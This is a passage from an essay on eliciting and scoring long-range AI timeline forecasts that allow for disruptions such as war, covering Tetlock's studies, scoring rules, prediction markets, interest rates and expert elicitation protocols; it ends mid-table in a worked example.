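An exception is *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023). It draws on forecasts that Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research identified superforecasters, collected in 1988 and 1997. He asked specialists and well-educated generalists which countries would openly become nuclear powers and, in 1997 only, which borders would change, over 5, 10 and 25 years. The last 25-year forecasts came due in 2022.

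The researchers used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Specialists averaged 0.034 on nuclear weapons and generalists 0.057, a statistically significant difference. Expertise gave no advantage on borders, where specialists scored 0.097 and generalists 0.092. Errors grew with the length of the forecast, about two and a half times as fast on borders as on nuclear weapons.

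This is some evidence that people can forecast slow political changes 25 years ahead. But the 1988 group had only 13 people and the 1997 group 34, and participants spent about a minute on each country. Tetlock and colleagues had also chosen topics that would give forecasters a fair chance. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a discussion of the results, suggests they reflect a mix of easy questions and unusually able participants.

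A war over Taiwan is more like the questions about border changes than those about nuclear weapons. A country needs years to build a bomb, and specialists can watch for signs of a programme. A government can decide to invade much faster. On average, both specialists and generalists underestimated how often borders would change, although only the five-year error was statistically significant. They overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons.

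Participants also increased their estimates too slowly over longer periods. An event with a constant risk and a 10% chance of happening within five years has a 19% chance within ten years and a 41% chance within 25. Most participants who gave at least 10% for the first five years gave lower estimates for later dates than a constant risk implies. A forecaster who does the same with the risk of war will adjust a long AI timeline too little, even if their estimate for the next five years is correct.

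The answer scale went up in steps of 10%, and the researchers told people to round anything below 5% down to zero, so someone who saw a 4% risk of a disruption would have recorded no risk. About 65% of answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues now recommend asking first whether an event will ever happen, then by what date it would be 25%, 50% or 75% likely to have happened.

### How one war would have changed the rankings

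In 1997, participants also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. Specialists in nuclear proliferation gave lower figures than the other participants for the next 25 years, but nearly the same figures for the next century.

| | Specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Chance within 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| Chance within 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| Chance within 50 years | 29% | 30% |
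| Chance within 100 years | 40% | 42% |
| Brier score for the first 25 years | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Brier score if a nuclear war had begun by 2007 | 0.85 | 0.73 |

Nobody used a nuclear weapon, so the specialists scored better. If a war had begun by 2007, they would have scored worse, although their reasoning in 1997 would have been the same. Tetlock and colleagues point out that we can never know whether the true annual risk then was 5% and the world was lucky, or whether it was a billion times smaller.

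People who thought nuclear deterrence was fragile gave much higher probabilities of nuclear war than those who thought it was robust. In the 2022 tournament, people who were more worried about AI also tended to be more worried about disease and nuclear war. One forecaster's high estimates for several disruptions may therefore reflect a single belief that the world is fragile, and shouldn't count as independent evidence that disruptions are common.

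### Blaming an outside shock

Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* describes how experts responded when their forecasts failed. Many didn't accept that they had been wrong about politics. Some argued that the predicted event had almost happened or would happen later. Others blamed an unforeseeable outside shock and said their forecast had applied only if other things stayed the same.

A disruption is sometimes a fair excuse for a failed forecast. A forecaster who predicts AI by 2030, assuming a stable world, has not made a mistake about AI if a war destroys the chip factories in 2028. But if the forecaster never stated that assumption, nobody can tell whether it was part of the forecast or made up afterwards. The forecaster might then blame a mild recession or a four-month blockade for the failure of a forecast that would have been wrong anyway.

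Forecasters will look for a disruption to excuse a failed prediction, but they have no reason to ask whether a lucky boom in investment helped a successful one. Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten milestones an 80% chance of arriving on time, and five do. If the forecaster blames outside shocks for three of the five misses and drops them, the success rate rises from 50% to 71% (five out of seven), which is much closer to 80%.

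Stating the condition in advance makes this harder. The AI Futures Project did so in August 2026, though its wording on wars is open to dispute. A fairer condition would name the events that count and the minimum delay. If such an event happened, both successes and failures would be removed from the record.

Tetlock and colleagues handled claims about what almost happened another way. They changed selected outcomes and rescored every forecaster. Treating Iran as a nuclear power from 2008, for example, slightly increased the specialists' advantage. This tests whether a result depends on one lucky outcome without letting individual forecasters choose their own exceptions.

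Scoring does less to keep forecasters careful when deadlines are far off. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the people most worried about AI in the 2022 tournament gave especially extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones. They suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm their views when they faced less risk of an embarrassing result.

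### How little a quiet year reveals

Even with honest forecasters and clear conditions, testing small probabilities takes a very large number of questions. Suppose one person gives a 1% chance to each of 100 independent events and another gives 3%. The chance that none of the events happens is about 37% (0.99^100) if the true rate is 1%, and about 5% if it is 3%. If none happens, the result favours the lower estimate by nearly 8 to 1, which is useful evidence but not proof.

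A single question on which the event doesn't happen is weak evidence for a 1% estimate over a 3% one. That outcome has a 99% chance under the lower estimate and a 97% chance under the higher one, so it shifts the odds toward the lower estimate by only about 2%. If the event happens, the odds shift toward the higher estimate by a factor of three. It would take about 54 questions without an event to cancel out that shift.

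Tournament organisers can rarely ask 100 independent questions about real disruptions. They could ask about war in a hundred pairs of countries, but one crisis might involve many of those pairs. If they asked only about war between the United States and China, they would get one answer a year, so the test above would take a century.

The disagreement in the 2022 tournament is even harder to settle. The median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe by 2100, and the median superforecaster 9.05%. The experts' estimate therefore implies an 80% chance of no catastrophe, and the superforecasters' about 91%. If the century ends without one, someone who initially considered the two estimates equally plausible should give the superforecasters' a 53% chance of being the better one.

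Records on easier questions haven't helped much so far in judging long-term risk estimates either. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that people's accuracy on the tournament's resolved questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that researchers don't know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events, and that the tournament's figures could be too high or too low.

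Forecasts of smaller disruptions are easier to test because these events happen more often. The chance that none of 20 independent events happens is about 36% if each has a 5% probability, but only about 1% if each has a 20% probability. An organiser could ask about recessions, export controls, factory closures and restrictions on AI training, and have a meaningful score within a few years. The score would help with the risks that change an AI timeline most, though it would not show whether the same people can tell a 1% chance of nuclear war from a 3% chance.

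## Rewarding honest answers when the world may be disrupted

People who can win money or status for accurate forecasts don't always have a reason to give their honest opinion, which depends on how the organiser scores forecasts. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes a bad method, in which the score is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Under this method, someone who thinks a die has a 17% chance of landing on 6 would expect a better score from reporting 5%, and the best score from reporting 0%.

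A proper scoring rule removes this temptation. The Brier score does it by squaring the errors. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability p and reports r. The penalty is (1 − r)² if the event happens and r² if it doesn't, so the forecaster expects a penalty of

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

Only the first term on the right depends on the report r, and it is zero when r equals p. Any other report makes the expected penalty larger.

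The logarithmic score, on which Metaculus bases its scores, is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. It is also proper, and it penalizes overconfidence severely. Raising a forecast from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 points if the event happens and loses 2.3 if it doesn't. Someone who ignores a small risk of war can therefore lose heavily, if somebody calculates the scores after the war.

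### Futures that pay nothing

The proof above assumes that the forecaster is scored in every future. Suppose a forecaster believes that AGI by a certain date is 50% likely, but that in 10% of futures a disaster will close the platform or kill its users before anyone is scored. Let y be the probability of a scored future with AGI and n the probability of a scored future without it. The forecaster now minimises y(1 − r)² + nr² by reporting r = y/(y + n). The logarithmic score gives the same result.

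| Futures that go unscored | Scored with AGI | Scored without AGI | Best report |
|---|---|---|---|
| All without AGI | 50% | 40% | 56% |
| All with AGI | 40% | 50% | 44% |
| Half of each | 45% | 45% | 50% |

A nuclear war that prevents AGI belongs in the first row, and a catastrophe that AGI causes belongs in the second. Two forecasters who both think AGI has a 50% chance could report 56% and 44% because they fear different disasters, and a reader would think they disagreed about AI. When a disaster would prevent payouts, an ordinary question rewards forecasters for reporting the probability of AGI *given that someone scores the question*, even though it is worded as a question about the unconditional probability.

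Disasters unrelated to AI push reported probabilities up. A question about AGI by 2040 can resolve "yes" in any year, but it can't resolve "no" until 2040. If a war in 2035 destroys the platform, forecasters will have been scored only if AGI arrived before then. A catastrophe pushes reported probabilities down only if it comes after AGI but before anyone can resolve the question.

Forecasters have little incentive to misreport on a question about AGI. In the first row of the table, reporting an honest 50% instead of 56% raises the expected Brier penalty only from 0.222 to 0.225. The incentive is much stronger on a question about the disaster itself. If nobody can collect a reward after human extinction, forecasters score best on a question about extinction by giving the lowest probability the site allows.

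A Metaculus user once made this point as a half-joke, and a commenter on the forum post *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* worried that other users took such remarks seriously. Another commenter replied that the reward was too remote to matter. They gave a 1% chance that a user would be alive in 2100, a 6% chance that Metaculus would still exist, and a 15% chance that the user would care, for a combined chance of about 1 in 10,000. Even a slight wish to be accurate should outweigh that. But they admitted that the argument for shading an answer might have some force over shorter periods, which would include most AI timelines. In October 2025, the forecast on jzima's Metaculus question *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (2017) stood at 1%, but there is no way to tell from that figure how many of the roughly 1,800 forecasters were answering for points.

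### How platforms resolve questions after a disruption

Metaculus has two resolutions for questions that its administrators can't settle. They resolve a question as "ambiguous" when nobody can establish what happened, and they "annul" it when the facts are clear but a key assumption of the question has failed. Forecasters receive no score in either case. If a data source disappears, the administrators try to find an equivalent. For its most important questions, Metaculus names the people who will make the ruling, and may replace anyone who becomes unavailable.

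These rules still work during a depression or a blockade of Taiwan, because someone at Metaculus will still be there to apply them. If a blockade delays AGI past a question's deadline, the question resolves "no" and forecasters who allowed for a blockade score better. Missing payouts are therefore a problem mainly for the largest disasters.

Annulment can bring the problem back for smaller disruptions. Suppose forecasters are predicting when a named company will reach an AI milestone, and the company closes in a depression. If the administrators annul the question, they leave one of the futures in which AI was late out of the scoring. Metaculus advises question writers to specify in advance what will happen if an assumption fails, but admits that writers don't always do so.

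The site's best-known AI timeline question is *When will the first general AI system be devised*. In early December 2026, the combined estimate of about 1,900 forecasters was April 2030. Users' lists of factors that could change the date include a Chinese war with Taiwan, strong American regulation and a burst AI bubble, so at least some users treat the forecast as unconditional. One criterion, as quoted in a copy of the question on the prediction market Manifold, is that the system must be able to pass a two-hour test against human judges. After a severe war, a capable system might exist without anyone organising such a test.

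Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, told forecasters it would not score their answers to *Will climate change be a cause of human extinction by 2100?* (2022), and an administrator later voided the question. A trader in a Manifold market on extinction before 2030 pointed out the market's implicit assumption that Manifold will still exist.

Another Manifold market relies on later opinion, as LEAP does. If humanity survives to 2100, the market's creator will ask experts what probability people should have given in 2023 to an AI catastrophe before 2075. The poll replaces an event that nobody could score. But the poll will happen only if humanity survives, and the experts will know that it did, so traders have good reason to expect a low answer.

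### Conditional questions and markets

Metaculus also offers "conditional pairs", in which forecasters give one probability for an event if a second event happens and another if it doesn't. The site annuls the half whose condition isn't met. Because it scores each forecast only when the condition holds, an honest conditional forecast earns the best expected score.

Forecasters have little reason to work on a forecast that applies only if an unlikely event happens. Metaculus scores a forecast for "if there is a war" only if the war happens, so if the chance of war is 2%, the chance that the forecast will be scored is also 2%.

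Even an honest conditional forecast doesn't reveal what the condition would cause. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two questions about COVID-19 deaths, one assuming that the American government requires masks and the other assuming that it doesn't. A forecaster may be sure that masks save lives and still predict more deaths with the requirement, because governments are most likely to impose it when many people are dying.

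Prices in a conditional prediction market, which cancels all trades if the condition fails, have the same defect. Suppose traders think AI is equally likely to be close or far off, and that governments are more likely to halt AI development if it is close.

| | AI is close | AI is far off |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that governments impose a halt | 70% | 10% |
| Chance of AI by 2035 with a halt | 60% | 10% |
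| Chance of AI by 2035 without a halt | 90% | 20% |

A halt makes AI less likely whether or not AI is close. If governments imposed one regardless of how close AI was, the chance of AI by 2035 would fall from 55% to 35%. But a market conditional on a halt would price AI by 2035 at 54%, and one conditional on no halt would price it at 38%. The first price is higher because governments are more likely to impose a halt when AI is close. An official who read these prices as the effects of a halt would wrongly conclude that halting AI speeds it up.

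Karger and colleagues recommend asking what would happen if the government acted immediately and everything else stayed the same. Forecasters then don't have to consider why the government acted. But nobody will see what happens both with and without that action, so events can't settle the question and an organiser needs another way to reward good answers.

### Predicting other forecasters

Karger and colleagues proposed reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters without waiting for the outcome. The organiser divides people with strong track records into two groups and scores each person by how close they come to the other group's median. The Astral Codex Ten post *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the most accurate answer as a "Schelling point", an answer that people settle on when they have to coordinate without talking. If all the forecasters expect the others to try hard, each does best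 by trying hard too.

Nobody has to survive until 2040 to collect the prize, so missing payouts are no longer a problem. The method can also reward forecasts for a stable world, since the organiser can ask both groups to assume no war happens.

One problem with rewarding forecasters for matching each other is that any answer can win if everyone expects it. Karger and colleagues imagine three people, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and win a prize only if their answers match. They could all write zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work. Whichever answer they all give, none of them gains by changing alone. The lazy answers stop winning if Anna always works hard, the others know that someone does, and everyone who works hard reaches the same answer.

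The researchers tested the method with 1,284 people in June 2021. Participants forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather. One group could win $100 for a good Brier score and another for matching the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters (reciprocal scoring), while a control group received prizes at random. The median participant was more accurate than the control group's average by 0.53 standard deviations with Brier scoring, 0.52 with reciprocal scoring and 0.34 in the control group. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of estimates, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than Brier scoring (0.51 against 0.61).

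In a second study, two teams of a dozen skilled forecasters predicted American COVID-19 deaths with and without 11 policies and two combinations of policies. The teams largely agreed, and the researchers judged that their recommendations stood up well in hindsight. Agreement alone would be weak evidence, because the scoring rewarded it.

Neither study tested whether forecasters overlook disruptions, and reciprocal scoring would not penalize them for doing so. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI by 2040 is 48% likely after accounting for war, but expects the other group to forget war and answer 60%. In Karger and colleagues' model, forecasters care about both the truth and the prize, so they report a weighted average of what they believe and what they expect others to say. This forecaster would report 54% if the two mattered equally, and 57% if the prize mattered three times as much. The model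 predicts honest answers only because it assumes that nobody's information is biased.

Karger and colleagues recommend large teams to deal with facts that few people know. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that they all miss it is 0.5%. A large team is therefore more likely to find an obscure report on chip factories, but its size doesn't help if all 50 take the question to be about a world without wars, because their errors are then no longer independent. An organiser can reduce this risk by telling both groups whether to count disruptions.

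### Rewarding answers that are surprisingly common

Reciprocal scoring discourages minority opinions. Drazen Prelec designed a method that doesn't, and Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, gives high scores to answers that are more common than people collectively predicted. Respondents choose an answer and also estimate what share of the group will choose each one. The main part of the score is

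log(actual share giving the answer / average predicted share),

where the average is a geometric mean. A second part rewards accurate predictions of the shares.

Suppose a panel answers the question "Is a war likely to delay AI past 2040?" On average, its members predict that 20% will say yes, but 30% do. Those who said yes score log(30/20), or about +0.41. The panel predicted that 80% would say no and only 70% did, so those who said no score log(70/80), or about −0.13.

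Honest answers score better because people reasonably treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think. Someone who worries about war will expect more people to share that worry than the average panelist does, and so will expect "yes" to be surprisingly common. This holds even for people who know they are in a minority. Frank, Cebrian and colleagues tested the method in *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments* (2017), which Karger and colleagues cite as showing that the method makes online surveys more honest.

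The method could reveal a worry about disruptions that a few forecasters were keeping to themselves. But it rewards sincere answers, which can still be wrong. If everyone overlooks war, answers no and expects everyone else to answer no, the actual and predicted shares of "no" answers are both 100%. The score is then log(1), or zero, so the method doesn't penalize the oversight. The theory also assumes that respondents start from the same background beliefs, which is doubtful for AI researchers and superforecasters.

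### Nearer questions that stand in for distant ones

An organiser can score questions that resolve soon, which avoids both missing payouts and having forecasters guess each other's answers. Forecasters might predict chip exports in 2027 or the length of AI training runs in 2028, and readers would give more weight to the long-range forecasts of those who did well. In a later paper on existential risk, Karger and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by also rewarding people for predicting which short-term questions other forecasters will find most informative.

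Nearer-term stand-in questions may not be closely related to the distant question. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a Forecasting Research Institute project with people who strongly disagreed about AI risk. It found that near-term economic effects and progress in many AI abilities were not strong cruxes, meaning that learning the answers would do little to resolve the disagreement. Questions about AI abilities should be more useful for forecasting timelines than extinction, but their answers still provide little evidence about the risk of war. Forecasters who all overlook disruptions can lose points on nearer-term questions only if a disruption happens before those questions resolve.

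### What interest rates can reveal

A bet on human extinction fails because the winner can't collect. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that interest rates might still reveal such fears. People who expect to die soon would save less now, so borrowers would have to offer higher rates to attract money. People who expect AI to make them rich would also save less, since an extra dollar will be worth less to them once they are rich.

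The simplest version of their argument uses the Ramsey rule,

r = ρ + g/σ.

Here r is the real interest rate (the rate after inflation), ρ measures impatience, g is the growth rate of consumption, and σ measures how willing people are to shift spending between years. If ρ is 1% and σ is 1, growth of 1% a year gives a real rate of 2%. If AI raised growth to 30%, the rate would be 31%. A risk of extinction works like extra impatience, so a 2% risk each year would raise the rate from 2% to about 4%.

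Some evidence suggests that people save less when they expect to die sooner. Chow and colleagues cite research in Malawi, where a new AIDS treatment that lengthened lives also increased saving. In the original online version of their argument, they noted that real interest rates over 30 to 50 years were low, and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in that period or markets were badly underestimating it.

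Rates have risen since, and the American 30-year real rate passed 3% in August 2026, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界 (*AI基建债券“吸金黑洞”推升实际收益率*, 2026). With the same ρ and σ, that corresponds to growth of only 2% a year. Expectations about AI are not the only cause of the rise. Robertson (*AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, 2026) connected it to heavy borrowing by AI companies and governments. Strategists at the bank ING thought AI explained about a fifth of the rise in long-term yields, mostly through expectations of growth (The News International, *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher*, 2026). Brooks (*How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, 2026) blamed government deficits instead, because yields hardly moved when AI shares fell sharply in November.

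Disruptions make interest rates even harder to interpret, because expecting a disaster that people survive has the opposite effect on rates from expecting extinction. Someone who expects to be alive but poor after a war wants safe savings and will accept a lower return on them. The table uses the standard model behind the Ramsey rule, with the same impatience and with growth of 1% in normal years.

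| What investors fear each year | Real interest rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | 2.0% |
| A 2% risk of extinction | 4.0% |
| A 2% risk that consumption falls by 40% | 0.6% |
| Both | 2.7% |

Investors who fear both disasters produce nearly the same rate as those who fear neither. A low rate could therefore mean that investors expect AI late, or that they expect it early but also fear a war. The rate can't provide a separate probability for either.

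Bond markets' response to new AI models also conflicts with the simple theory. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, examined US government bond yields around the dates of 30 model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which Metaculus forecasters moved their AGI date earlier, whereas the theory predicts that yields would rise.

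In Andrews and Farboodi's main model, the average fall in yields could mean that investors lowered their forecast of annual consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points. It could also mean that they lowered their estimate of the yearly chance of extinction or an end to scarcity by 0.098 percentage points. Greater fear of a survivable disaster would lower yields too, but Andrews and Farboodi found that uncertainty about consumption seemed to contribute little to the fall.

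Other explanations don't require investors to be pessimistic about growth. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) cites a model by Caleb Maresca in which AGI raises growth from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. Households gain unequally from AGI in this model, so average growth is a poor guide to what savers expect. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) had earlier objected that economic growth "is not really one thing". Chow and colleagues partly accept this objection, because new kinds of goods could keep extra money valuable even to rich people, who would then have no reason to save less.

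The pattern also depends on which models researchers include. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, added open models, which anyone can download and modify, and found that long-term yields moved in opposite directions after open and closed releases. Bond prices suggest that investors take AI seriously, but are too ambiguous to give a timeline or show how much disruption investors expect.

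### Prizes and reputations

Even a proper scoring rule can encourage exaggeration if only the best scores earn anything. Suppose 100 forecasters all believe that AI by 2030 is 60% likely, and an organiser divides $100 among those with the best score. If everyone reports 60%, each receives $1. If one person reports 100% instead, that person has a 60% chance of winning the full $100, which is an expected prize of $60.

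Metaculus divides its tournament prizes in proportion to the square of each person's total score relative to other forecasters, and pays nothing for a negative total. It admits that people with totals near zero might win "a tiny bit of money" by exaggerating, but considers the effect negligible in a tournament with many independent questions. AI timeline questions are less independent than most, because a single breakthrough can settle several of them.

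Publicity can work like a prize for the top score. A forecaster who leaves out disruptions gets an earlier date, which makes a better headline, and can blame an outside shock if the forecast proves too early. Fear of ridicule can also lead forecasters to omit disruptions, as Lifland suggested when explaining why *AI 2027* contained so few strange events. Forecasters who want to seem cautious have the opposite incentive, because allowing for wars and depressions gives them a later date that is easier to defend.

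There is little direct evidence that concern for reputation changes the AI timelines people publish. The closest evidence comes from the 2022 tournament, where the people most worried about AI gave especially extreme forecasts only for distant dates. Those forecasts could reflect a lower risk of embarrassment, but the forecasters may also have sincerely believed that most of the danger lay further ahead.

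## A procedure for eliciting both numbers

Ecologists, engineers and drug companies often use expert elicitation, a structured way of questioning experts, to get probabilities for things nobody has measured yet. Most of its methods also suit AI timelines. *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts* (Hanea, Hemming and Nane, 2021) compares three established protocols.

- In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), experts first give private estimates. They then discuss their differences and agree on what a "rational impartial observer" would believe after listening to them.
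- In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), experts give private estimates, discuss each other's answers and then give second private estimates. The organiser averages these.
- In Cooke's classical model, experts answer alone. They also answer "seed" questions to which the organiser knows the answers or soon will, and those who do well on them get more weight.

### How the protocols treat background assumptions

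SHELF requires experts to agree on a precise definition before they give any numbers, but the definition may still leave unclear whether the forecast counts disruptions. *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (O'Hagan, 2019) describes a 2014 workshop on how common long-term illnesses would be among people in the UK aged 85 and over in 2035. The five experts assumed "business as now", and a few days later they received a questionnaire about other scenarios. It is unclear from that phrase alone whether the first forecast allowed for a pandemic such as COVID-19, which killed many people in that age group six years after the workshop.

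IDEA relies on discussion to reveal when experts have understood a question differently. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) asked 76 people 14 questions about the Great Barrier Reef, such as how many crown-of-thorns starfish divers would find. The agencies that collect the data had checked the questions for clarity, but two questions were still ambiguous. This seems to have caused a wide spread in the first answers, and the organisers clarified both questions before the second round.

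Experts in Cooke's model give written reasons for their answers but don't discuss them with each other. If half the experts assume a stable world, the weighted average mixes forecasts that count disruptions with forecasts that don't, unless the organiser spots the difference in the written reasons.

### Asking about quantities that affect each other

SHELF's "extension method" fits forecasts that depend on disruptions most closely. Experts estimate one quantity for several possible values of another, and the organiser combines the answers, weighting each by how likely that value is.

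Holzhauer, Hampson and colleagues (2021), in *Eliciting judgements about dependent quantities of interest*, used it at the drug company Novartis to forecast how much a new drug would reduce asthma attacks. No earlier trial had measured the drug's effect on attacks, but one had measured its effect on certain white blood cells in patients' phlegm. Five experts estimated the reduction in attacks, first assuming the drug cut the cell count by 65%, then assuming cuts of 50%, 75%, 60% and 70%. A computer combined their answers with the trial data on cell counts. SHELF also has a tool for cases where the second quantity can take only a few values, which here could be "disruption" and "no disruption".

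The same experts found it hard to say how likely two of the drug's effects were to fall on the same side of their medians. The facilitator then asked how likely one effect was to be above its median if the other was, and the experts tentatively agreed on 70%. An answer of 50% would have meant no link. Cooke's approach uses a similar question, according to the Dutch environmental agency PBL.

Conditional questions are still harder than ordinary ones, and O'Hagan knew of essentially no research on which of them people answer most reliably. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) cites two studies in which experts who were better at estimating single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities were linked. An organiser who weighted AI forecasters by their record of predicting benchmark scores might therefore give the most influence to poor judges of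 how AI progress affects the risk of war.

### What the validation studies found

Cooke's model has a long record because its seed questions let researchers score every expert. In *Expert elicitation*, Colson and Cooke (2018) reviewed 33 applications of the model from 2006 to early 2015. Fewer than a third of the experts were statistically accurate, meaning that the true values fell within their ranges about as often as their stated probabilities implied. The weighted combination of experts was more accurate than a simple average and gave narrower ranges.

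In the Great Barrier Reef study, group averages almost always outperformed individuals, and discussion improved both. *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process*, by IDEA's developers, reports that the protocol has also produced accurate predictions of which scientific findings other researchers could replicate.

SHELF has less evidence behind it. Novartis combined the experts' answers with other data and calculated a 4% chance that the asthma drug would meet its targets and win approval. The drug failed in its main trials, but Holzhauer and colleagues don't want to draw strong conclusions from a single case. Hanea and colleagues know of no experiment large enough to show which of the three protocols works best.

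An organiser can probably question experts online. Cruickshank (2018), in *Does the Elicitation Mode Matter?*, found no significant difference between online surveys and face-to-face interviews where the two were directly comparable. The participants were students answering questions about things like basketball attendance, so the result may not apply to AI experts.

### Two ways to find unstated assumptions

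Decision analysts check a question's wording by imagining a clairvoyant who knows every fact about the future but won't interpret vague words. The question isn't ready if the clairvoyant would need to ask what it means. "Will transformative AI arrive by 2035, assuming no major disruption?" fails this test because the clairvoyant would need to ask whether an 18-month chip shortage counts as a major disruption.

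Defining a disruption as "an event that delays AI by two years" fails too. The clairvoyant can see that a war destroyed Taiwan's chip factories in 2029, but not when AI would have arrived without the war. The organiser should therefore use the length of delay to decide which events matter, then describe those events by something observable, such as a fall in the computing power that developers use.

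A stable-world question can never fully pass the clairvoyance test, because the clairvoyant would always need to know more about what had prevented the disruptions. The organiser can at least specify what stays the same, such as competition between countries.

The research organisation RAND developed the other method, assumption-based planning, for the US Army. Planners list the assumptions behind a plan and pick out those that are both "load-bearing" (the plan would have to change if they failed) and "vulnerable" (they could fail within the planning period). They then choose warning signs to watch for and actions that would protect each assumption or prepare for its failure.

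An interviewer can treat an expert's forecast as the plan. Someone who extrapolates recent progress to 2035 probably assumes that developers will keep getting more chips each year. That assumption is load-bearing if its failure would lower the forecast by 10 points or more. It is vulnerable because a war over Taiwan could make it fail. The expert may not have considered that the forecast depends on Taiwan.

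### The question sequence

1. Define the AI milestone and the deadline.
2. Decide what counts as a disrupting event and how long a delay matters, but don't show the expert yet.
3. Ask for the unconditional probability of reaching the milestone by the deadline, without naming any disruptions.
4. Ask which assumptions the answer depends on and what could make them fail. Then show the definition of a disrupting event.
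5. Ask for the probability that a disrupting event comes first, meaning before both the milestone and the deadline.
6. Ask for the probability of reaching the milestone by the deadline if a disrupting event comes first, and if none does.
7. Combine the answers to steps 5 and 6, and compare the result with the answer to step 3.
8. Show the expert any mismatch and let them revise either side.
9. Ask for the stable-world probability.

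In step 4, the expert names risks before seeing the organiser's definition because the experiments on prompting suggest that people can give too much weight to examples someone else supplies.

The length of delay that matters depends on the deadline. At the end of 2026, a two-year delay would take up more than a fifth of the time left until a deadline at the end of 2035, so two years is a reasonable threshold for that deadline. For a forecast about 2028, six months might be enough.

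The example in this section uses these definitions:

- The AI milestone is the existence of AI systems that can do at least 95% of the tasks people were paid to do in 2025, including physical ones, as well as a typical worker and at no greater cost.
- A disrupting event is anything that cuts the computing power used worldwide to develop new AI by at least half from its peak, and keeps it below that peak for at least two years.

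The second definition covers a war, a pandemic, a depression or a deliberate halt without listing them. It leaves out a mild slump that only slows the growth of computing power, so experts should allow for that in both of their answers to step 6. The organiser also needs to name who will make the ruling and a substitute. Hemming and colleagues could not score a question about stranded turtles because the method of collecting and reporting the data changed during the study.

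| What the interviewer wants | Model wording |
|---|---|
| Unconditional forecast | "What is the probability that the AI milestone is reached by 31 December 2035? Count every way the future could go. If the milestone hasn't been reached by then, for any reason at all, the answer is no." |
| Chance of disruption | "What is the probability that a disrupting event happens by 31 December 2035 and before the AI milestone?" |
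| AI after a disruption | "Consider only the futures in which that happens. What is the probability that the milestone is still reached by 31 December 2035?" |
| AI without a disruption | "Now consider only the other futures. What is the probability that the milestone is reached by 31 December 2035?" |
| Stable-world forecast | "Suppose something prevents every disrupting event until the end of 2035, while companies and countries go on competing over AI as you would otherwise expect. Don't treat the lack of disruptions as evidence about AI. What is the probability that the milestone is reached by 31 December 2035?" |

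For each probability, the interviewer can ask for the lowest and highest plausible values before the best estimate, as in IDEA. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* describes using this format to estimate the chance that a scientific finding will replicate. Hanea and colleagues recommend it for one-off events because it may make people think harder about the best estimate, though they say this idea needs more testing. They would use only the best estimate in later calculations.

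### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are illustrative. An expert sees a 20% chance that a disrupting event comes first. The expert gives the AI milestone a 60% chance by the end of 2035 if no disrupting event comes first, and 25% if one does. The combined forecast is

0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 25% = 53%.

If the expert's direct answer in step 3 was 60%, the same as their figure for futures without a disruption, they probably left disruptions out. The interviewer can ask, "Did your first answer allow for the 20% risk you just described?"

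A direct answer of 45% has other likely explanations. The expert may have started from a published forecast that already allowed for war, then lowered it for war again. They may also have counted something that the definition of a disrupting event leaves out, such as regulation that slows AI without halving the computing power used to develop it. If they forgot about that regulation in step 6, the 60% should perhaps have been 50%, which would make the combined forecast 45% too.

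Small mismatches mean little because people round their answers. If the expert rounded all three parts to the nearest 10 percentage points, the combined forecast could be anywhere from about 46% to 60%. Rounding to the nearest 5 narrows the range to 50% to 56%. The interviewer should therefore ask for answers to the nearest 5 points or finer, and decide beforehand how large a mismatch to ask about.

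The interviewer also shouldn't present 53% as the right answer. Splitting up a question doesn't reliably improve estimates of ordinary probabilities, and the expert may have a better sense of the whole than of the parts. The expert can change the direct answer or any of the parts, or leave the mismatch and explain it. Answers that match can still be wrong, for instance if the expert greatly underestimates the risk of war.

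### Getting from the parts to the stable-world forecast

The 60% in the example is a conditional forecast. It may differ from the expert's stable-world forecast because of the selection effect that made AGI look closer in Alice's case. Imagining 100 futures makes the difference easier to see.

| | AI by the end of 2035 | No AI by then |
|---|---|---|
| No disrupting event comes first | 48 | 32 |
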